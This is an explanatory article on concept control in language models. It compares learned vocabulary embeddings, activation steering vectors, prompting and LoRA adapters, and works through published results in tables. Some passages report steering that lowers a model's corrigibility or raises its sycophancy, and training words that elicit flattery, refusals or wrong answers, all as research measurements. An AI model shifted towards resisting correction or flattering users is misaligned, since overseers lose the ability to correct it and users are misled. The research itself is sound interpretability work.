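# Learned token embeddings and activation steering vectors as ways to control concepts in language models

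## Four ways to make a model express a concept

A large language model is a program that continues text by computing a probability for every possible next piece of a word, picking one, appending it and repeating. People who build and use these models often want shorter answers, less flattery, fewer invented facts or, in one set of experiments, more mentions of islands. This research uses *concept* loosely to mean any such property of a response.

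Four methods for controlling a concept appear often in the literature. Prompting means asking for the concept in the request. Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples, which changes its weights, the numbers set by earlier training. The other two methods leave the existing weights unchanged. One adds a new word to the model's vocabulary and trains only that word's vector. The other adds a vector to the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it runs. Both changes are small and easy to undo, and when one works, where it acts is a clue to how the model represents the concept.

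### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each vocabulary item has an embedding, a list of d numbers that represents it at the model's input. In GPT-2-XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, d is 1,600. The embeddings form a matrix E with one column per item, so looking up the embedding h of a token x means computing h = Ex.

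A language model keeps a vector h for each token position in a text. The vector starts as the token's embedding. Each layer in turn computes something from it and adds the result back. Steering researchers call this running vector the *residual stream*, a term they take from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021). After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

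Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network. Attention moves information between positions. At each position, the layer computes a query vector, compares it with the key vectors from that position and every earlier one, and adds up those positions' value vectors, weighted by how well their keys match the query. The feed-forward network then processes each position separately. A token can therefore affect only its own position and later ones.

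### One request, followed through each method

Suppose someone asks a model "How do I get promoted?" and wants a brief answer. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) found that when Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google, answered general questions like this one, its default answers averaged 787 words.

The most obvious way is to add a sentence to the prompt, such as "Be as concise as possible." Only the text has to be stored, and deleting it turns the method off. Its tokens enter at the input like any others, each at its own position, and influence the answer through attention.

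A learned word replaces the content of that sentence. Hewitt and colleagues add a new word, such as ~short, to the model's vocabulary. Its embedding, e_c, starts as a copy of the embedding of a neutral existing word, which for ~short was "accurate". They put the new word in a request, "Give me a ~short answer", and pair the request with brief responses. Gradient descent then adjusts e_c in many small steps until the model assigns high probability to such responses, while the rest of the model stays frozen. The result is one new vocabulary entry with a vector of d numbers, which the user applies by typing the word.

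A steering vector v also consists of d numbers, but an engineer adds it to the residual stream partway through the network. The most common way to compute v is the *difference in means*. The engineer runs the model on examples with the concept and examples without it, records the average activations at one layer for each set, and subtracts the second average from the first.

v = (average of h over examples with the concept) − (average of h over examples without it)

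To steer a model towards brevity, for example, the two sets could be short and long answers. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) uses a stricter, paired version called CAA. Each pair repeats the same multiple-choice question with a different answer letter at the end, one for the behaviour and one for its opposite. CAA takes the difference in activations at the answer letter and averages it over all the pairs. Because the two texts in a pair differ by a single token, most of what is unrelated to the behaviour cancels out. While the model writes, CAA multiplies this average by a chosen steering strength α and adds it to the activations at every position after the prompt. A negative α steers the model towards the opposite behaviour. Steering this way requires access to the model's internals, which users of chat products normally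 lack.

Fine-tuning a model on brief answers would change its weights so that it answers briefly. A full fine-tune produces a second model as large as the first. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method that needs less storage. It freezes a d × k weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B (d × r) and A (r × k), where r may be as small as one or two. For an input x, the layer outputs W₀x + BAx. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unaltered model. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, a LoRA with r = 4 on two kinds of attention matrix took 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the full model. An operator can merge BA into W₀ and subtract it again later. While BA is in place, it affects every token of every request.

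| Method | Stored item | Point of entry | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence in the prompt | Text | Model input, at the sentence's own positions | Write or delete the sentence |
| Learned word | One vector, e_c | Model input, wherever the word occurs | Type the word or leave it out |
| Steering vector | One vector v, a layer l and a strength α | Residual stream at layer l, usually at every generated position | Set α in the code that runs the model |
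| LoRA | Matrices A and B for each adapted weight matrix | The adapted weights, at every position | Load or unload the matrices |

The four methods differ little in the resources they need to run. Stanford NLP Group's *On representation steering* (2025), a blog post by Zhengxuan Wu, calculates the overhead for a model with 7 billion weights and a text of 4,096 tokens. A 100-token steering prompt adds about 2.5% to the memory that holds keys and values, a steering vector about 0.02%, and a LoRA with r = 8 at one layer about 0.39%. The prompt's share shrinks as texts get longer. Wu concludes that researchers should treat prompting as the baseline to beat, since steering's low overhead is a weak reason to prefer another method.

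### Replacement and addition

Write h for the residual stream at one position. The two vector methods then look like this:

| | Learned word | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | h = e_c | h ← h + αv |
| Layer | Input, before the first layer | A chosen layer l |
| Positions | Those where the word occurs | Usually every generated position |

On paper the first operation replaces a vector and the second adds one. The gap is narrower than that. Let e_w be the embedding of the word from which training started ("accurate", in the brevity case), and let δ be the change that training made to it. Then

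e_c = e_w + δ

Typing ~short is therefore equivalent to typing "accurate" in the same position and adding δ to the residual stream there, before the first layer, with strength 1. A learned word is an additive change made only at the input layer and only where the word occurs. Any other word could serve as the reference point, but the starting word is the natural choice because δ then starts at zero and ends up containing everything training added. δ can be large, since Hewitt and colleagues noticed that trained embeddings could become unusually large.

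δ directly changes one position, passes through every layer, and affects the response only through later positions that attend to it. A vector v added at layer 13 at every generated position skips the earlier layers and can affect the answer without attention to a particular word. The layers in between are nonlinear, so no general formula converts one vector into the other, and whether a given v can have the same effect as a given δ has to be tested experimentally.

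One early result shows that steering from the input can work. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) built a vector for the topic of weddings by subtracting GPT-2-XL's activations on a blank prompt from its activations on the word "weddings". They tried the vector at each layer in turn and counted wedding-related words in the output. It had an effect even at the first layer. It worked best at layer 6, where steering succeeded over 90% of the time against a baseline of about 2%, and weakened after that. Because they add the vector to a layer's input, a vector for the first layer is the difference between token embeddings, which is the form δ takes. Weddings are an easy case, though, because a single common word already names the topic.

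### Where the methods came from

Both vector methods build on earlier work. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) froze the language model T5 and trained a few extra embeddings, called a "soft prompt", which they placed in front of every input for a given task. For the largest T5, with 11 billion weights, a soft prompt of five tokens has 20,480 trainable numbers. At that model size, soft prompts matched full fine-tuning on a standard set of language-understanding tasks. Two years later, Turner and colleagues introduced activation addition, which computes a steering vector from a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", without any training. Panickssery and colleagues found that one pair was too noisy to work across behaviours and prompts, so they averaged over hundreds of pairs. Later papers often cite this work under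 the name Rimsky.

Learned words, in the sense used here, began with *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025). The paper starts from the premise that humans and models divide up the world differently, so each has some concepts the other lacks. Its best evidence is an earlier study that extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human, and taught them to four top grandmasters, who had not known them but could learn them. The paper treats both understanding and controlling a model as problems of communication, and people who lack a shared word for something usually coin one.

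They expect several benefits from coining new words. Users can combine a new word with existing ones, such as "extremely" or "not". A new word also guards against assuming that the model's concept matches our own. For example, OpenAI researchers found a single activation that tracked the sentiment of a text and called it the "sentiment neuron", a familiar label that can lead people to make that assumption.

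Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that a long enough description in existing language may capture any concept, but they object to the length, which would be like having to describe a house every time you wanted to mention one. If such a description exists, a long prompt might produce the same behaviour as the new word, and the word's advantage would lie in its convenience and how well it combines with other words. Hewitt et al. more firmly reject the claim that the gap will close by itself as models improve, because systems that surpass people in some field will, by definition, have concepts that people lack.

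Their experiments, on a Gemma model with 2 billion weights, are a proof of concept. First, they replaced "Ensure" in the instruction "Ensure that the response is between 600-1000 words" with a new word, whose embedding started as a copy of the one for "Ensure" and was then trained. The model never met the length limits on the test questions with the ordinary instruction, but met them much more often with the trained word. They trained a second word to make the model's answers more varied. When asked to guess a whole number from 1 to 9, the model normally picks 5 and 7 so often that even 100 guesses would include a randomly chosen target only about 20% of the time, while ten uniformly random guesses would include it 69% of the time. The new word spread the guesses out and raised the success rate sharply.

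The third word is the most interesting because it conveys a concept from machine to human, rather than from human to machine. Its training data were the responses that Gemma itself had rated highest. Asking for "extremely" that kind of response gave an average self-rating of 3.8 out of 5. Asking for "extremely not" that kind gave 3.2, a modest difference, although no negated request had appeared in training. None of these tests compares the word with a steering vector or a LoRA trained on the same examples, so they show that the method can work but not how it ranks among the alternatives.

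The position paper's method also guarantees, without the need for an experiment, that the model's output is unchanged when the new word is absent from the prompt, because the model computes with exactly the same numbers as before. This holds only if the model never produces the new word itself, so Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim set the word's score to minus infinity whenever the model picks a token. A merged LoRA and a soft prompt in front of every input offer no such guarantee, because both affect all requests until someone removes them. A steering vector at zero strength also leaves the model unchanged, but an operator has to change the setting between requests, whereas the person writing the prompt can choose whether to use the learned word. An ordinary sentence in the prompt has the same property. The guarantee does not ensure that including the word will change brevity without affecting accuracy.

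### What a comparison can mix up

A finding that learned words beat steering vectors, or the reverse, could have at least five different causes. Readers tend to assume the cause is where the method intervenes, which can be the input, a middle layer or the weights. The number of positions also varies, even among studies that all describe their method as steering, and a poor result for a vector added at one position is weak evidence of how the same vector would perform at three hundred. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) adds the vector only at the final token position. CAA adds it at every position after the prompt. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025), which extends CAA to larger models, adds it at every position, including those in the prompt.

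The methods also differ in how they produce the vector. A difference in means is computed from the model's activations on examples, without checking whether adding it has the desired effect, whereas training corrects a learned word thousands of times to produce that effect. Gradient descent can also fit a steering vector to example responses, which makes it a *supervised steering vector*. Comparing a learned word with a difference in means therefore tests training against averaging at least as much as it tests the input against the middle of the network.

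The methods also differ in the data they use. Turner and colleagues can build a steering vector from just two words, while Panickssery and colleagues use pairs of multiple-choice examples that differ only in the answer letter. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) uses unpaired prompts, comparing those on which the model already shows a behaviour with those on which it does not. A learned word is usually trained on complete answers, which contain far more information about what a good brief answer looks like.

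Finally, the methods differ in how people use them. A word's effect depends on the phrasing around it. Steering has an adjustable strength, α, and a researcher who tries twenty values and reports the best one has tuned the vector but not the word. Vogels and colleagues also let the strength vary with each input and position. A fair test would hold as many of these factors constant as possible, for instance by training a word and a vector on the same responses with the same objective.

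The usual labels don't help distinguish these methods. Columbia University's *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Hewitt's summary of the work on new words, describes the technique as a fine-tuning method or a steering method and adds that "they're really the same family of things". If so, it is more useful to ask which methods a result compares and how they differ.

### Eliciting, suppressing and the gap closed

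To *elicit* a concept is to make it more frequent or stronger, and to *suppress* it is to make it rarer or weaker. A method that succeeds at one may fail at the other. Panickssery and colleagues measured the average probability that Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta, gave to the answer showing a behaviour on 50 test questions. For corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction or changes from people, the probability was 0.57 without steering. Adding the steering vector raised it to 0.83, and subtracting the vector lowered it to 0.45. For sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear, the probability was 0.63 without steering. Subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered it to 0.56 as intended, but adding the vector also lowered it, to 0.60.

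Raw scores like these are hard to compare across concepts, since one concept may come in words per answer and another in marks out of ten. Hewitt and colleagues convert them into a share of the distance between two fixed points. Let b be the untouched model's score, t the score of the training data and x the score under the method. Then

gap closed = (x − b) / (t − b)

For the concept of brevity, b is 787.1 words and t, the average length of the brief answers in the training data, is 90.1. With the learned word, the model's answers averaged 54.0 words. The method therefore moved the score by 54.0 − 787.1 = −733.1, while the full gap is 90.1 − 787.1 = −697.0, which gives a ratio of 1.05, or 105%. The minus signs cancel, so the same formula works whether a concept's score should go up or down. A method that made answers longer than 787.1 words would get a negative ratio.

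A figure above 100% means that the method overshot its examples, which may or may not be desirable. For example, a model that gave an empty response to every question would close 113% of the brevity gap. Because the measure only records how far a method moved one property, a study that relies on it also needs separate scores for whether the text is fluent and still answers the question.

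## Training new words for seven concepts in Gemma

The brevity example above comes from a larger set of experiments that Hewitt and colleagues published in October 2025 and presented at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. Their earlier position paper had shown only that a learned word could work. In the new experiments, they trained words for seven concepts in Gemma-3-4B-IT and varied in turn the loss function, the wording of the request and the number of learned words in it.

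### The training examples

For each concept, Hewitt and colleagues took 700 questions from LIMA, a varied collection of instructions for language models, and added an instruction asking for the concept to each. A stronger model then answered each question three times, which gave 2,100 examples per concept. The instruction for brief answers was "Be as concise as possible", and the one for flattering answers was "Flatter the user in your answer as much as possible". The instruction for single-sentence answers was several lines long and offered the model a $5,000 tip.

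They then replaced the instruction with "Give me a ~concept answer", where "~concept" stands for the new word, and paired each prompt with two responses. The chosen response was the stronger model's answer, which showed the concept, and the rejected response was the kind of answer Gemma gives by default. The training examples didn't describe the concept, so the embedding had to learn it from the difference between the chosen and rejected responses.

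The starting word was "accurate" for three concepts (long, short and single-sentence answers) and "single" for the other four (frequent use of the word "like", flattery, refusals and wrong answers).

### The loss function

The obvious way to train the word is to raise the probability of the chosen responses and ignore the rejected ones. Hewitt and colleagues tried this likelihood loss but got better results from APO-up, a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, describe the family of losses to which APO-up belongs. They start from a quantity called the reward, which measures how much training has changed the probability of a response y to a prompt x:

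r(y) = β log [ p_θ(y | x) / p_θ₀(y | x) ]

Here p_θ is the model during training, p_θ₀ is the model before training, and β is a constant, which Hewitt and colleagues set to 0.2 in the position paper. The two models differ only in the new word's embedding. A positive reward for a brief answer therefore means the answer has become more likely than it was before training, when ~short had the embedding of "accurate".

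Write y_c for the chosen response, y_r for the rejected one, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) for the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The DPO loss is

−log σ( r(y_c) − r(y_r) )

It shrinks as the chosen response pulls ahead of the rejected one, and levels off once the lead is large. Because it depends only on the difference, training can also reduce it by making both responses less likely, provided that the rejected one loses more. Hewitt and colleagues ran into this problem with their first learned words. Both probabilities fell, and the model's text degenerated. APO-up adds a second term that depends on the chosen response alone:

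L = −log σ( r(y_c) − r(y_r) ) − log σ( r(y_c) )

The second term penalizes training that makes the chosen response less likely. Before training, both rewards are zero, each term equals log 2, and the loss is 1.39. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the chosen response by 10 and that of the rejected response by 30. With β at 0.2, the rewards are then −2 and −6. The first term, which is the DPO loss, falls to 0.02, but the second rises to 2.13, bringing the total to 2.15. If the chosen response instead gains 10 and the rejected one loses 10, the first term is again 0.02, but the second falls to 0.13 and the total to 0.15.

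The formula above differs by one sign from the one in both papers on learned words. Written out in full, the difference between the rewards is

β log [ p_θ(y_c | x) / p_θ(y_r | x) ] − β log [ p_θ₀(y_c | x) / p_θ₀(y_r | x) ]

Hewitt and colleagues print a plus sign between the two halves, as they did in the position paper. The definitions in D'Oosterlinck and colleagues require a minus sign, as does the position paper's description of DPO as measuring the ratio of chosen to rejected "relative to the original likelihood ratio". The sign matters in practice because a 90-word answer, having fewer tokens, is usually far more probable than a 787-word one. If their log-probabilities differed by 200 at the start, the plus sign would make the quantity inside σ equal to 80. The first term would then be practically zero before training began, so it could do almost nothing to train the word to produce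 brief answers. The plus sign is probably a misprint copied from one paper to the next, but only the training code could confirm that.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues focus on two losses, APO-zero and APO-down, rather than APO-up. They allow for variants with extra constraints, such as requiring the better response to have a positive reward, and the second term of APO-up encourages this. They also warn that raising the probability of the "better" responses helps only if those responses are better than what the model already produces. This condition is easy to meet for a learned word, because "better" means only that the response has more of the concept.

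### Seven concepts, one request

Hewitt and colleagues tested each word on 100 LIMA questions not used in training. A program counted words, sentences and uses of "like", and Gemini-2.5-Pro, a much larger Google model, rated flattery, refusals and wrong answers from 1 to 10. The last two columns of the table show how much of the gap was closed by training the same word with the likelihood loss, and by using a prompt with ten examples and no trained word.

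| Concept and measure | Untouched Gemma | Training data | Learned word | Gap closed | Likelihood loss | Ten examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long text (words) | 778.0 | 1,511.7 | 1,045.9 | 36% | 4% | not tested |
| Short text (words) | 787.1 | 90.1 | 54.0 | 105% | 103% | not tested |
| Single sentence (sentences) | 42.9 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 98% | 99% | 71% |
| Use of "like" (% of words) | 0.3 | 9.0 | 9.3 | 103% | 30% | 13% |
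| Flattery (1–10) | 1.6 | 8.5 | 8.7 | 103% | 65% | 30% |
| Refusal (1–10) | 1.3 | 9.1 | 8.7 | 95% | 79% | 67% |
| Wrong answer (1–10) | 1.3 | 7.6 | 7.8 | 103% | 110% | 49% |
| Average | | | | 92% | 70% | 46% |

With six of the seven words, Gemma's answers showed the concept nearly as strongly as the training data did, or more strongly. With the word for "like" in the request, about one word in eleven of Gemma's answers was "like". However, the percentage of the gap closed can overstate a method's success. The single-sentence word closed 98% of its gap by cutting the average answer from 42.9 sentences to 1.9, yet many answers still had more than one sentence. That remaining difference barely affects the score, although it matters most to someone who wants exactly one sentence.

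The word for long text was the exception: it made answers only about a third longer than usual, while the training answers were almost twice the usual length. The embedding may not be the cause, because Hewitt and colleagues also gave Gemma a long written instruction to be exhaustive, based on the model's own descriptions of the word, and it closed only 39% of the gap. A stronger model wrote the training answers, and a model with 4 billion weights may be unable to write 1,500-word answers however it is prompted.

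For the seven concepts, Hewitt and colleagues do not report how Gemma responds when directly given an instruction such as "Be as concise as possible" or "Flatter the user in your answer as much as possible." The percentages measure how well the new word reproduces a stronger model's response to the instruction, but a user who could type the instruction would also want to know how Gemma itself responds to it.

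The choice of loss mattered much more for some concepts than for others. The likelihood loss did about as well as APO-up, or slightly better, on short text, single sentences and wrong answers, but far worse on "like", flattery and long text. This is probably because most of a flattering answer is ordinary advice, so a likelihood loss mostly trains the word to predict that advice. The rejected response contains ordinary advice too, so comparing the two responses focuses training on the flattery. Changing the loss moved the average by 22 points even though the method still acted at the same place in the model, so comparisons between a word and a steering vector should also hold the loss constant.

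For five of the concepts, Hewitt and colleagues tested a prompt that defined an untrained word, "~foo", with ten examples. Each example was a question with an accepted and a rejected answer, and the prompt asked Gemma to use the word in the same sense from then on. Gemma closed 46% of the gap on average with this prompt, and about 100% with the trained words for the same five concepts. This is evidence that Gemma learns more from training an embedding than from reading examples, although the training also used far more data, 2,100 examples rather than ten. Showing Gemma many more examples would quickly become impractical, because ten default answers of nearly 800 words each already add about 8,000 words to every request.

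Larger models did well without a trained embedding. With the same ten examples, Gemini-2.5-Flash closed 96% of the gap on average and Gemini-2.5-Pro closed 86%. Both did worst on wrong answers, at 41% and 40%, below Gemma's 49%. Flash also reached 140% on "like", which helps lift its average above Pro's. Examples in the prompt may therefore be enough to teach a capable model simple concepts, and the advantage of a trained word in Gemma may partly reflect how poorly a small model learns from its prompt. Hewitt and colleagues did not train embeddings in the Gemini models, so their results cannot show whether the advantage disappears as models improve.

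### Rewording the request

Hewitt and colleagues tested whether the learned words also worked in requests worded differently from the training sentence, such as "Answer in a ~concept manner" and "Give me an answer which is ~concept". When the requests for one concept varied in wording, the words closed 75% of the gap, compared with 101% for the original wording. These tests used the same five concepts as the ten-example prompt.

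They then retrained the words on ten positive phrasings and six negated ones. For the negated phrasings, they swapped the responses so that an ordinary answer became the chosen one. The retrained words closed 96% of the gap on varied requests. This gain may have come partly from longer training, which generally ran for ten times as many steps, and from overlap between the training and test phrasings. For example, the test phrasing "Give me an answer which is ~concept" had appeared in training, though "Answer in a ~concept manner" was new.

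Retraining also lowered the average on the original wording from 101% to 94%, mostly because the word for "like" dropped from 103% to 62%.

| Type of request | One training phrasing | Several phrasings | Several phrasings and a norm penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 101% | 94% | 106% |
| One concept, varied wording | 75% | 96% | 105% |
| One concept, negated | 76% | 89% | 91% |
| Two concepts | 52% | 76% | 54% |
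| Two concepts, one negated | 80% | 76% | 89% |
| Average | 77% | 86% | 89% |

The norm penalty in the last column is meant to limit the unusually large embeddings that training can produce. An embedding's norm is its length as a vector, and APO-up does not limit it. The learning rate may have contributed to the growth. In the position paper, Hewitt and colleagues used a rate of 0.02, which they call very large by ordinary standards but acceptable when training changes so few numbers.

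A very long embedding could keep the learned word's position from taking in much from the words around it, including a "not" or the name of another concept. Each layer rescales the residual stream before reading it but adds its output to the unscaled vector. If that vector is very long, the additions hardly change its direction.

To limit the growth, Hewitt and colleagues added a hinge penalty to the loss:

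0.1 × max( ‖e_c‖ − 1, 0 )

where ‖e_c‖ is the norm of the new embedding. The penalty is zero as long as the norm is at most 1, and above that it increases in proportion to the excess. It restored the word for "like", which rose from 62% to 116% on the original wording, and it raised the overall average from 86% to 89%.

Despite that average, the penalty lowered the score on requests for two concepts at once, such as a flattering answer in a single sentence, from 76% to 54%, almost back to the level of the words trained on one phrasing. If long embeddings kept words from combining, the penalty should have raised this score. The average also counts overshooting as an improvement. Moving from 94% to 106% on the original wording counts as a gain of 12 points, although both scores are equally far from the training data. The rest of the penalty's advantage comes from the two negated rows. The average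 over the other rows is 88.7% without the penalty and 88.3% with it.

### Negated requests

For the negated rows, Hewitt and colleagues measured the gap closed as usual and subtracted the result from 100. A request such as "Give me a not ~flattery answer" would therefore score 0 if it produced answers as flattering as the training data, and 100 if it had no effect.

A word that had no effect would therefore score 100%. The untouched model hardly shows any of these five concepts, so there is almost nothing to suppress. It scores 1.6 out of 10 for flattery and 1.3 for refusals and for wrong answers, uses "like" for 0.3% of its words, and writes 42.9 sentences where the concept calls for one. Even if "not ~flattery" brought every answer down to the lowest rating, 1, the gap closed would be (1 − 1.6) / (8.5 − 1.6) = −9%, for a score of 109%. The maximum for refusals is 104%. Scores of 76%, 89%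 and 91% are all below the 100% that Gemma would get with no learned word in the prompt.

The numbers measure leakage, the extent to which a concept gets into the answer despite the "not". Words trained on one phrasing leaked about 24% of the gap on average, and words trained on several phrasings leaked about 11%. The second group closed 96% of the gap in positive requests, so they clearly affected Gemma's answers, and adding "not" cancelled most of that effect. This supports the idea that a learned word can work with ordinary grammar, although the second group's training had included both negated test phrasings word for word.

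Cancelling a word's own effect is different from suppressing a concept that the model would otherwise express. The training data could not have taught suppression, because the chosen response to a negated request, even "the opposite of ~concept", was an ordinary answer. A test of suppression would have to start from a model that often expresses the concept, such as one that habitually flatters its users, or from questions that elicit it.

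Requests with one positive and one negated concept have a milder version of the same flaw. If the two halves count equally, a pair of words with no effect would score 0% on the positive half and 100% on the negated half, for an average of 50%. The 89% reached with the norm penalty is well above that, but only part of it reflects control over the answer.

### Five concepts from AxBench

Counting words or instances of "like" is a narrow test, so Hewitt and colleagues also tested five random concepts from the text category of AxBench, a benchmark for comparing steering methods. These concepts are odder than the first seven. One is references to islands and geographical locations, and another is different forms of the word "write". With the island concept, the model answers the question about getting promoted by describing being surrounded by water with no way to reach the promotion mainland.

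This time, Gemma produced its own training data. For each of 670 instructions, it wrote three answers to a prompt that described the concept and others to a prompt that did not mention it. Hewitt and colleagues then trained a new word to replace the description in the first prompt. Gemini-2.5-Pro scored answers to 100 new instructions as 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for fluency, and for how well they followed the instruction. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes it zero.

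| Concept | Concept score | Fluency | Instruction | Overall, learned word | Overall, concept described | Overall, no concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands and places | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.89 | 1.89 | 1.92 | 0.40 |
| Forms of "write" | 1.87 | 1.98 | 1.93 | 1.78 | 1.76 | 0.00 |
| Payments and salaries | 2.00 | 1.97 | 1.56 | 1.54 | 1.72 | 0.12 |
| Streams and streaming | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.91 | 1.91 | 1.89 | 0.01 |
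| Images and data types | 2.00 | 1.99 | 1.83 | 1.82 | 1.81 | 0.00 |

Fluency hardly suffered, and the concept was almost always present. The answers were weaker at following the instruction, above all for payments, where the overall score of 1.54 is nearly the same as the instruction score of 1.56. An answer with 2 for the concept, 2 for fluency and 1 for the instruction would have an overall score of 1.5, so if many answers had lost a single mark for the instruction, the overall average would be clearly higher than the instruction average. The two averages match only if most of the answers that lost marks for the instruction scored zero on it. Roughly one answer in five must therefore have mentioned payments but failed to do what the user asked.

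This experiment also tested the same model with a plain English description of each concept, a comparison missing for the first seven concepts. Averaged over the five concepts, the learned word scored 1.79 and the description 1.82, although the description was scored on the training instructions rather than the 100 new ones. It is impressive that a single trained vector did about as well as the prompt that generated its examples, but it gave no more control over these concepts than the prompt did.

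### Short, numerical and likely

Hewitt and colleagues trained each of the words above separately, but they also trained three words together, for concepts that tend to conflict. A *short* answer has fewer characters than a reference answer, a *numerical* answer has more digits, and a *likely* answer has a higher probability according to a Gemini model, by at least 0.03 nats (a unit of log-probability) per byte of text. Short answers leave less room for numbers. Most people would not know how to write an answer to which Gemini assigns a higher probability.

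The researchers used Gemini to make answers shorter or more numerical, and sampled it many times to find more likely ones. If an answer met more than one criterion, they also used it as an example for the combined request. The training set had 264 examples for short alone, 289 for short and likely, and 60 for all three. The word for likely was hard to train by itself, so they gave the examples for likely alone ten times the usual weight.

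The alternative was few-shot prompting with five examples of the requested combination. The goal score for each request is the harmonic mean of the success rates for the requested concepts.

| Requested concepts | Few-shot prompting | Learned words |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Numerical | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Likely | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Short and numerical | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Short and likely | 0.70 | 0.70 |
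| Numerical and likely | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| All three | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Few-shot prompting did better than the learned words on shortness and slightly better on numbers. The learned words' advantage came from the likely concept, which five examples can hardly convey. This fits the original argument for new words, which was strongest for concepts that people can't describe well.

The new word for "likely" seems to partly mean "short". When asked for a likely answer, Gemma also gave a short one 63% of the time. Asking for a short answer produced likely responses 72% of the time, compared with 67% when asking for a likely one. Hewitt and colleagues argue that the word does more than shorten answers, because only 4% of responses were short when they asked for answers that were both numerical and likely. But only 24% of those responses were likely, so most of the effect on likelihood disappeared when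 the answers were no longer short.

When all three concepts were combined, 39% of responses with the learned words were short, 47% were numerical and 67% were likely, compared with 40%, 87% and 24% with few-shot prompting. The learned words raised the likelihood figure but cut the numerical one by nearly half. Their harmonic mean is higher because it depends most on the lowest of the three figures. The harmonic mean combines three separate success rates, so it does not show what share of responses met all three demands at once, which for the learned words was at most 39%.

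### The missing steering vector

Hewitt and colleagues compare their learned words with the untouched model, the training data, examples in the prompt and, for AxBench, a description of the concept. The October 2025 version of the paper has no steering-vector baseline, even though AxBench is a benchmark for comparing steering methods. Hewitt and colleagues mention steering vectors only when discussing earlier work, where they give one practical reason to prefer a learned word, which is that it requires no change to the model's computation as it runs. The 92% average is therefore not evidence that a word controls these concepts better than a vector would. A test could use the same chosen and rejected responses to compute a difference-in-means vector or to train a steering vector with the APO-up loss.

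## A new word against fine-tuning on the same data

In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) ran a similar matched comparison, but with LoRA instead of a steering vector. They trained two new words in Mistral 7B Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion weights, and then trained LoRA adapters (sets of LoRA matrices) on the same responses with the same APO-up loss. They also tested the original model with the written instructions used to produce the training data, a test that Hewitt and colleagues did not report for their seven concepts.

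### Two words in Mistral

The word ~short meant answers of under 50 words, and ~kidmode meant answers that a grade-school child could follow. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote a chosen and a rejected response to each of 1,030 LIMA questions. The rejected responses for ~short were 400–450 words long, well above Mistral's average of 303, and those for ~kidmode were PhD-level technical explanations.

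The embeddings for ~short and ~kidmode both started as copies of the embedding for "general". During training, each question ended with "Give me a ~short answer" or "Give me a ~kidmode answer". Park and colleagues left out these instructions when they trained the LoRA adapters, so one adapter learned to answer every question briefly and the other as if for a child. The adapters had rank 8 and altered the query and value matrices in each attention layer.

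The test used 300 other LIMA questions. A program counted words, and GPT-4o-mini rated how child-friendly each answer was from 1 to 10.

| Method | Short: mean words | Short: gap closed | Kidmode: mean rating | Kidmode: gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched Mistral | 303.1 | 0% | 3.0 | 0% |
| Training data | 41.2 | 100% | 7.5 | 100% |
| Written instruction | 54.7 | 94.8% | 6.9 | 85.7% |
| Learned word | 53.0 | 95.5% | 6.1 | 69.2% |
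| LoRA | 346.3 | −16.5% | 5.7 | 60.3% |
| Both words together | 81.7 | 84.5% | 4.1 | 23.4% |

The trained word and the written instruction performed almost equally on brevity, differing by less than two words, and the instruction did clearly better on child-friendly answers. As with the AxBench concepts in Gemma, a trained word gave no more control than a sentence describing the concept.

LoRA's score on brevity looks absurd because the adapter was trained on 41-word answers, yet it made Mistral wordier than before. The cause was a minority of answers in which the model repeated the same sentences until it reached the 2,000-token limit. If such an answer has about 1,500 words, roughly one in five must have run on like this to pull the mean up to 346. The median answer had 75.5 words, which corresponds to 86.9% of the gap. That percentage may be too high or too low by an unknown amount, since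 it puts a median into a formula whose other two numbers are means. Even so, the adapter had clearly learned to be brief but sometimes failed to stop. When its answers did end properly, they still tended to be longer than those produced with the new word.

Using both words in one request worked poorly. Answers grew from 53 to 82 words, and the child-friendliness rating fell to 4.1, closer to unmodified Mistral than to ~kidmode alone. Each word had appeared in training only by itself and in a single sentence, and Gemma's words also combined poorly under those conditions. Brevity may also leave less room for a friendly explanation. A run with both written instructions would show how much of the loss comes from the concepts themselves, but Park and colleagues don't report one.

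GPT-4o-mini also rated accuracy and relevance from 1 to 10, to check that the methods had not shortened answers by removing their substance. The median was 9 for every method. The unmodified model had the highest mean score, each word alone scored slightly higher than LoRA and the written instructions, and the two words together scored lowest, although Park and colleagues describe most of these differences as insignificant. The median reflects only typical answers, so it could stay at 9 even if the one answer in five that never stopped scored badly.

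### Matched settings and fair settings

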